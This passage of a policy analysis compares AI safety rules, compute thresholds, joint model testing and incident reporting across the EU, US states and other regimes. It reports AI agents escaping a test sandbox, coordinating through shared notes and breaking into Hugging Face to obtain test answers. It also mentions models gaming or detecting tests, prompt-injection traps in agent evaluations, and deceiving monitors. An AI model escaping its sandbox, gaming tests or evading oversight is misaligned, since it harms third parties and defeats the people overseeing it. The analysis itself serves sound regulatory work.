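| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, unless the provider proves an exception | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
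| South Korea, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 | No | Probably |
| China's framework | No compute test | Guidance applies | Guidance applies |

If the company sells the smaller version in Europe, it has to assess severe risks and answer to the AI Office. It has no obligations under California's SB 53, even if its headquarters are in San Francisco. To pass 10^26 operations in initial training alone, it would have to use about 83 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion.

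Because the compute thresholds differ, it is easier to reuse EU safety work in California and South Korea than the reverse. Any model that meets the compute test in either place also exceeds the EU's, so a company that sells it in Europe will already have an EU safety file to draw on. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has an EU file but no equivalent elsewhere, and a government outside the EU that wanted to see that file would have no compute-based duty in its own law to rely on.

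### Later training and modified models

The formula works best for *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever worked. If this later stage uses a lot of compute, a company that counted only pretraining could wrongly think it was exempt.

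In California and New York, the training compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU also counts compute cumulatively. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects a provider below the threshold to keep tracking its total. South Korea's test refers to cumulative compute, which suggests that it also counts later training.

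The formula is also less reliable for reinforcement learning. The model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from, and generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A company would get a better estimate from how many chips it used, for how long and how intensively. The Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design.

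Under SB 53, a company also counts as a frontier developer from the start of training if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations on the model. If it planned the extra 8 × 10^25 operations from the outset, the law applies from the first day of training, but if it decided on them a year later, the law applies only from the time of that decision.

In the EU, the Commission's rule of thumb is that a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For the example model, this limit is 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore be a provider if the original developer had kept its figures secret, but not if it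 had published them.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build it, so someone could remove the safeguards and stay far below the limit. The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its FAQ, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers only when they exceed the one-third threshold.

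California's SB 53 is less clear. If a second company takes the original model and adds the 8 × 10^25 operations itself, it plainly becomes a provider in the EU. Under SB 53, the definition of a frontier model includes compute from "the original training run", which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. But a frontier *developer* is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and the second company used only 8 × 10^25. The text supports either reading of whether that company is a frontier developer, and the question will matter more as companies do heavier training on models that others have released.

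### Models that never go on sale

A company may use its best model internally for months before any release. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the EU market, such as use in processes essential to a product the company sells. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, argues that internal research models still fall largely outside the Act. The same doubt about coverage applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

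SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. On this point, California's law covers more on paper than the EU's rules do, even though its compute threshold is ten times higher. Signatories of the EU code could reuse much of the risk assessment they do during development for this.

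### Is compute the right test?

Compute is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training, and it combines the size of a model and the amount of data into one number. But the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if one company has better data or methods, and a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California's legislators also recognised that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks and that further laws could be needed.

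A yearly review in California could bring the figures closer together. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider the thresholds in international standards and federal law, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check this. The Commission can change the EU's figure, but neither it nor the department has to consult the other.

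A single worldwide compute threshold would be convenient but isn't essential. It would help more if companies calculated compute the same way everywhere and every government accepted the result. Governments could then set different thresholds and still agree on whether a model exceeded each one.

### Which risks count

The EU code has four compulsory risks, and the table splits the first, weapons of mass destruction, into two rows.

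| Risk | EU code | Bletchley and Seoul | California and New York | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Nuclear |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Bletchley | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
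| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Disinformation at Bletchley | No | Yes |

South Korea has no row because its duty for high-performance AI is to manage risks throughout a system's life, and it doesn't list specific dangers. China's framework is the broadest, since it also covers everyday problems such as biased output and leaked data. The Paris and New Delhi texts name none of the five risks.

Almost all the frameworks cover weapons and loss of control, so these risks are the best candidates for shared tests. If a company measures how much its model would help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, the results are relevant in the EU, California and China. Outside the EU and China, tests for manipulation are relevant to fewer frameworks.

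California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU sets no such thresholds for harm, and its definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A model that slowly persuaded millions of voters to believe something false might be a serious matter for the AI Office, but it would not meet the two states' definition.

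The two American laws also differ from the EU code on cyberattacks, because they cover attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. They probably wouldn't cover an attack on a hospital in which a criminal gang used a model as a skilled assistant and approved each step. The code covers this kind of help, so a company that tested only for autonomous attacks would not have done enough to meet it.

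The word "manipulation" can also refer to different dangers. The Seoul ministers mentioned it as a way for a model to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it. In the EU code, harmful manipulation means changing the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of important decision-makers. A company could have excellent evidence that its model does not deceive staff and still know little about whether a customer could use the model to run a propaganda campaign.

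Finally, California and New York exclude information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by showing that the same information is in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. This rule is sensible because companies could otherwise use one dangerous release to justify the next.

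### The promise of shared thresholds

After governments agree that a risk counts, they still have to decide how much of it to accept. In their Seoul statement, as published by the Australian Government, ministers promised to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

Like the companies' own thresholds, these would signal a need for safeguards rather than an outright ban. The ministers suggested judging the risk by a model's abilities and limitations, how well its safeguards resist attack, how people might misuse it and how many people it reaches.

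The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That was a fair description, but the ministers had committed only to "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

The deadline passed, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains thresholds or a list of dangerous capabilities. This left the companies' own thresholds as the only ones available.

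### Each company draws its own line

The EU code lets the companies that sign it decide when a risk is too high. Under Measure 4.1, each company defines its own *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger for a particular systemic risk. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company then explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

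Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One treats the risk as unacceptable once a model could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. The other treats it as unacceptable only once a model could guide someone with no training. If both models can help the graduate but not the novice, the first company has to hold its model back or add safeguards, while the second can go ahead. Both may be following the code, as long as each can justify its tiers to the AI Office.

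The AI Office sees both frameworks, so it could press the second company to explain why its threshold is so much higher. Over several years, this might produce something close to a common European threshold, but other governments would see little of how it came about.

California and New York take the same approach. A large developer describes the thresholds it uses, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Developers therefore have an incentive to set lax or vague thresholds, because it is easier to catch a company breaking strict and precise ones.

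### Should governments set common thresholds?

The best reason for common thresholds is that companies have an incentive to set theirs too high. A developer that holds back a model loses sales to competitors, and it may be tempted to relax its threshold if those competitors release something similar. A common threshold would remove part of that temptation. It is also odd for a private company to decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear.

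Common thresholds would also help governments rely on each other's work. If South Korea and the EU set the same threshold for biological weapons risk, each could use the other's finding that a model had crossed it. Without common thresholds, a foreign official who reads that a model is in a company's "tier 3" has to find out what the company means. The companies' promise in Seoul to align their thresholds with international agreements also means little while governments have agreed on no thresholds.

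The main objection is that governments don't yet know enough. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi proposes letting companies design their own practices and giving public bodies the power to check their claims, an approach that SB 53 largely adopts. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter rules.

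Defining when a risk is too high is also difficult in practice. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Most governments could readily sign that, but they would still have to agree on what "substantially" means, which test measures it and who the test subjects should be. In negotiating this, they might settle on whatever the least demanding government would accept, and companies could then treat that as all they had to do.

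These objections are strong against a single number fixed for years, but weaker against defining dangerous capabilities, which was the second half of the Seoul promise. Governments could agree on a short scale for the help a model gives with biological weapons, from helping trained specialists to helping novices, and ask companies to report where each model falls on it. Companies would still choose their own limits at first, but anyone reading two safety frameworks could tell which was stricter. Governments could revise the scale as the tests improved.

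Some American states are now considering going further than SB 53. In November 2026, California published recommendations that include safety and security standards for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). In New York, a separate senate bill, also called *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks by July 2028. The office would have to consider international standards, but governments have so far produced very little on thresholds for severe risk.

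## Testing models jointly across borders

Even if governments agreed on a scale for dangerous capabilities, two of them could test the same model and rate it differently. The government testing bodies in the International Network have run three joint exercises to find out how far their results differ and why. In the first, three institutes tested the same model on school maths problems, and each got a different score.

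### How a government tests a model

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Testing this takes six steps, and another institute could reasonably do each one differently.

1. The institute gets access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but for a closed one the institute depends on the company, which may offer the version customers use or one without safeguards.
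2. It defines what it is measuring. A model that answers exam questions in virology may be poor at guiding somebody through laboratory work.
3. It chooses the questions, often from a public *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. If the model saw the questions in training, its score will be too high.
4. It tries to bring out the model's full ability, for example by rewording the instructions, allowing more time to reason or supplying tools. Testers call this *elicitation*.
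5. It runs the test and scores the answers. Software can mark multiple-choice questions, but for long answers institutes often use a second AI model as the judge.
6. It checks the transcripts for faults and writes a report.

Elicitation is probably the hardest step to standardise, because an institute can always try harder to draw out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers explore with a handful, refine their method on roughly 70–80% and keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report, since refining the method on those questions could inflate the score.

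Two institutes that record the same model name may have tested different versions, because companies that host a model may compress it to save computing power, which can change what it is able to do. A model can also get around a test, for instance by searching for the answers online, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Its output may not show that it has detected the test.

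In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. To use that finding, a foreign regulator would need to know which version the institute tested, what tools the model had and how closely the simulations resembled real use.

### The Network and its change of name

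In November 2024, six months after the Seoul Statement of Intent, testing bodies from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to launch the Network. Its mission statement lists the European Commission and nine countries as members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The membership has not changed since. China is not a member, so the Network has no Chinese counterpart to help it test Chinese companies' closed models.

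The AI Office represents the EU and, unlike the British and American institutes, is a regulator as well as a tester. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records that the Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. This gives the Office first-hand knowledge of how other institutes work, which it would need before relying on their results.

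In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the UK had also become the Network's coordinator. In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

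The new name describes the work fairly, since the joint exercises had been about methods from the start, but it no longer states the purpose. Members of a network for measurement don't have to explain why they are measuring reading comprehension, as members of a network for AI safety would. National politics probably played a part in the change too. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, wrote that the centre would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

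The Network's first guidance document, which members completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, bears out the worry about purpose. It is for outside evaluators and covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools;
- tests of how a model tends to behave;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

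These tests bear most directly on the EU code's four compulsory risks. To judge the danger from the virus model, for example, a regulator would want to see how much it helped real amateurs and how easily they could get round its filter. The Network may cover these subjects later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round.

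### Three joint exercises

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | All ten members | All except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four main models, all anonymous |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | 10 | 9 |
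| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Largest gap | 9.4 points between institutes | AI judge and humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in one language | AI judge and humans disagreed on 41% of tasks in one language |

The first exercise shows most clearly how method affects results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had institutes from Singapore, the UK and the US test Meta's Llama model on a benchmark of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, more than five percentage points below another institute's. The teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in how long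 an answer could be. After corrections, the scores were 96.2% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The faulty set-up had more than doubled the model's measured error rate.

On a reading test, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had kept their instructions basic. None of these choices was a mistake, but if a law had set a threshold at 80, only the American result would have exceeded it. Better software cannot close a gap of this kind. Governments would have to agree in advance how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

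### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model. Singapore ran the tests, an AI judge marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked the marks.

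Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though for privacy they were weaker in English. The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, which the judge accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The judge accepted the model's answer, which advised consulting a lawyer and explained what the test would need, but the human reviewer rejected it.

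Local law also affected the marking. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noted that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. Regulators will therefore find it harder to share results on copyright or privacy than on weapons.

For the cybersecurity part, the members agreed on a single set-up before they began. The UK then ran Mistral Large about 800 times on one benchmark and 130,000 times on another that France had developed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on the instructions first made the review faster than in November. This suggests that institutes can remove some differences with little effort by planning together.

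### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

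One model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, but also if it refused a harmless request, and sometimes if it could not use its tools. A regulator who treated the failure rate as the rate of dangerous behaviour would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

The two AI judges did worse than the judge in the second exercise. One disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In one case, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than humans but were stricter in Mandarin, so a regulator could not correct for their bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

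In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the AI Office and Australia gave two other models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. They began with the same settings, then changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but about 10% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect.

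When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes a model's output more random, Model E's Intercode scores fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models, a small error that would have led a regulator who read only the summary to adjust the wrong test.

Faults in the test environment also hurt the models' performance. A search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Anyone who saw only the final score could have taken those failures as evidence that the model was less capable.

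Some of these findings may not hold for stronger models. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But the Network's 2026 guidance cites separate British work in which higher token limits raised success rates on cyber tasks. An institute that used the 2025 limit today could underestimate a model that makes better use of additional tokens.

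### How a shared test could count

The Seoul commitments and the EU code both leave room for tests by public bodies, but neither obliges a regulator to accept one.

Under Seoul commitment I, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations, including those from any body that their home government deems appropriate. The United States could name the British institute as such a body, and American companies would then have promised to consider its findings. This would be an easy way to give a foreign test some standing, but a weak one, because a company can consider a result and decide that it changes nothing.

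Measure 2.1 of the EU code, written by Samwald and colleagues, applies when a company draws up its list of possible risks. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The measure gives the Network, under its old name, as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office endorsed the Network, and the Network then published evidence that current models could sabotage water systems, signatories would have to consider whether their own models posed that risk. They could not use the Network's evidence to skip their own tests.

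The rule on outside evaluators, in Appendix 3.5, is more promising. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. None of these conditions depends on nationality or excludes public bodies, so a government institute could plausibly qualify. The company must include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The results of a British test could therefore reach the AI Office without an agreement between the UK and the EU.

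Under one of the appendix's two exceptions, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. To show this, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not raise the risk.

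The second exception applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for a half-hearted search. Government institutes could make the exception harder to use by answering such calls.

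After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model meets the "similarly safe or safer" test. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the results by no more than 30 business days. Published results would be available to every regulator, including those with no right to see a Model Report.

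### What two regulators would have to agree on

Two regulators could use the same test result only if both knew exactly what the institute tested and how. The code and the Network's guidance already call for much of the same information.

| What has to match | EU code | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Describe the versions on the market and how they differ | Record the version, the host and all relevant settings |
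| Access | Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | State whether safeguards were on and why |
| Elicitation | Try at least as hard as the likely misusers could | Record each change and keep the final questions separate |
| Scoring | Explain the method and compare with human results where applicable | Check AI judges against a sample of human marks |
| Report | Provide all relevant results and at least five random samples from each test | Keep full records and state the uncertainty |

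The code and the Network's guidance differ most on elicitation. The code sets a minimum level of effort, while the Network mainly asks evaluators to record what they did. A well-documented test could therefore follow the guidance and still be too weak for the AI Office. The records would at least let the AI Office see this and ask for more work.

Reporting may be easier to settle, but the members have not yet done so. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that reports should explain methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. Participants at the San Diego meeting could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. They also left open how much to publish when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. National limits on sharing models and results could block an exchange even between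 institutes that use the same template.

Suppose the British institute tests the virus model in March with its safeguards off and finds that it can guide a novice. In May, the company releases a slightly updated version with a filter. The March result is still good evidence that the underlying model has the dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the filter works. The AI Office could accept the March result and ask for a new test of the filter. To decide whether the update was small enough for the March result to still apply, it could use the code's conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

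The regulators could use different risk thresholds. If the institute reported that novices completed seven of ten laboratory stages with the model's help, one government could find this acceptable and another could find it unacceptable. If the institute reported only "pass", the result would be useless to any government whose threshold differed from the one used in the test.

Regulators also have good reason not to rely too heavily on a single test. The institutes found the fault in the 2024 maths scores because three of them had tested the same model. If the other two had accepted Singapore's 89.9%, the error might have gone unnoticed. Regulators could keep much of this protection by sharing the full records and repeating a small sample of the questions, which would take far less work than a second complete test.

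The Network's accounts of its joint exercises and its 2026 meetings mention no case in which one regulator relied on another's result. The exercises were not designed for that purpose. The members did not say which model earned which score in the second exercise and kept the models anonymous in the third, and they warned in February 2025 that the results did not show whether any system was safe to release. The AI Office's enforcement powers are also still new. Its first chance to rely on a foreign test will probably come when a company attaches an institute's report to its Model Report, because the AI Office would still make the final decision and would not need the mutual recognition agreement required to accept a foreign certificate.

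## Reports and incident notices under several regimes

A foreign institute's test result will usually reach the AI Office as an attachment to a company's Model Report. The same company may also have to publish a safety framework in California, report publicly on how it is keeping its Seoul commitments, and answer questions from the OECD. It could write much of this material once and reuse it. Incident notices are harder to combine because governments define incidents differently. When agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI probably had five days to report it to the AI Office, while California did not require a report.

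### Routine reports

| Document | What the company writes | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitment VII | How it is carrying out the commitments | The public; trusted actors get more | No fixed dates |
| EU Model Documentation Form | How it built and tested the model, and what the model can do | The AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model | At release, then kept current |
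| EU Model Report | Why the severe risks are acceptable, with test results | The AI Office | By release, then regular updates |
| SB 53 safety framework | How it handles catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed at least yearly |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | What risks arise when it uses its own models | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Periodically |
| Hiroshima report | Answers to the OECD's questions about its practices | The public | In voluntary rounds |

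The Model Documentation Form belongs to the code's Transparency chapter, so companies fill it in even for models without systemic risk. The form is mostly descriptive, but the Model Report has to make an argument, and the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. For the model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, one such condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass the filter, which the AI Office would then know to watch for.

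The Model Report also covers information that few companies would volunteer to a regulator. The company must explain how it uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and supply the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The report also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans.

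The Hiroshima report is voluntary and much more general. Developers use the OECD's reporting framework to explain how they follow the G7's code of conduct, answering questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and internal governance. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in 2025. The answers are public, so governments with no right to see a Model Report can use them, but no regulator can demand the evidence behind them.

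### What a company could write once

Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 study by a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, compared documentation requirements in eight frameworks. They included the Seoul commitments, the AI Act, the Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe convention. Four items came up most often:

- technical documentation;
- instructions for use;
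- information about data sets;
- incident reports.

Most of the frameworks contained little detail on the content or format of these documents. Partnership on AI saw this as an opportunity, since governments could still agree on a standard version before their requirements became fixed. It urged the drafters of the EU code to make compatibility with other frameworks a priority, and the G7 to add detail to the Hiroshima code on a similar timetable.

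One of the eight texts, Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending a requirement for developers of the largest models to report their safety test results and cybersecurity protections to the US Department of Commerce. The comparison also predates the final EU code and SB 53, which supply some of the missing detail.

A company can save work by writing the most demanding version first and cutting it down. Suppose the developer of the virus model has tested how far novices get with the model's help. It writes up the method and results in full for the Model Report, with samples from the test. It can then put a summary in its public documents for Seoul and California. The OECD answers need only a general account of how it tests for such dangers. A company that started with the OECD answers would have to write the Model Report almost from scratch.

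The code makes this a little easier by letting a company refer to documents it has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating them, and cover several closely related models in one report. It does not let the company refer to reports that only another government has received (Samwald et al.), so the company would have to send those to the AI Office as well.

Some parts will always need separate treatment. The six-month development plan is commercially sensitive and has no obvious use to the public, and businesses that build on a model need practical instructions that a risk report doesn't contain.

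### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code replaces that phrase with deadlines that depend on the harm.

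| Regime | What the company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |
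| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition as California | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It then has 60 days to send a final report with a root cause analysis. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert recorded.

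The five-day category has a weaker legal basis than the others. Article 3 of the Act defines serious incidents by their effects on people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not list cybersecurity breaches. Signatories to the code have agreed to report these breaches anyway, but a company that has not signed could argue that the Act does not cover a breach with none of those effects.

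California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower in most respects, and New York and Illinois use the same one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

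The EU and California definitions each cover incidents that the other leaves out. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days but would not have to report the theft as an incident in California. If a model deceived its developer during ordinary internal work and the developer caught it in time, California might require a report. Under the EU code, this would probably be a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The developer might have to update its Model Report, but it would have no incident deadline to meet.

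The OECD has designed a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria that describe what happened, the harm, and the AI system and its context. Countries can use it with their own laws. It standardises how incidents are described, but not which incidents companies must report, to whom or by when. In draft guidance on Article 73, which sets a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission says that it seeks to align with the framework "wherever possible". The guidance does not cover the separate Article 55 duty on the most capable models.

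### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but agents running on them could still fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents found a flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

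The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July 2026 they used exposed passwords and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers, obtain internal credentials and download four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board where they shared what they learned, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also got into accounts on other services, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

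Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by the end of the month some had used it to get online. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline after finding that somebody had gained administrator control, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

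Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal data sets and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. It found no tampering with the models that its users download, but it did not know which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

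For four days, therefore, the victim could describe the harm but not what caused it, and the developer had not connected its own records of the cause to the harm. For cases like this, the code commits signatories to look for incidents in press reports, police reports and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report incidents to them.

### Who was entitled to a report?

The dates below count from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

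| Regime | Does it cover the intrusion? | Who would receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and EU code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, if it had applied |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | New state AI office | 23 July, if it had applied |
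| Hiroshima code | Encourages developers to work towards incident reporting | Not fixed | None |
| Seoul and New Delhi commitments | No duty to report incidents | None | None |
| ASEAN guides | Only a proposal for shared definitions | None | None |
| African, Latin American and Arab texts | No duty on developers | None | None |

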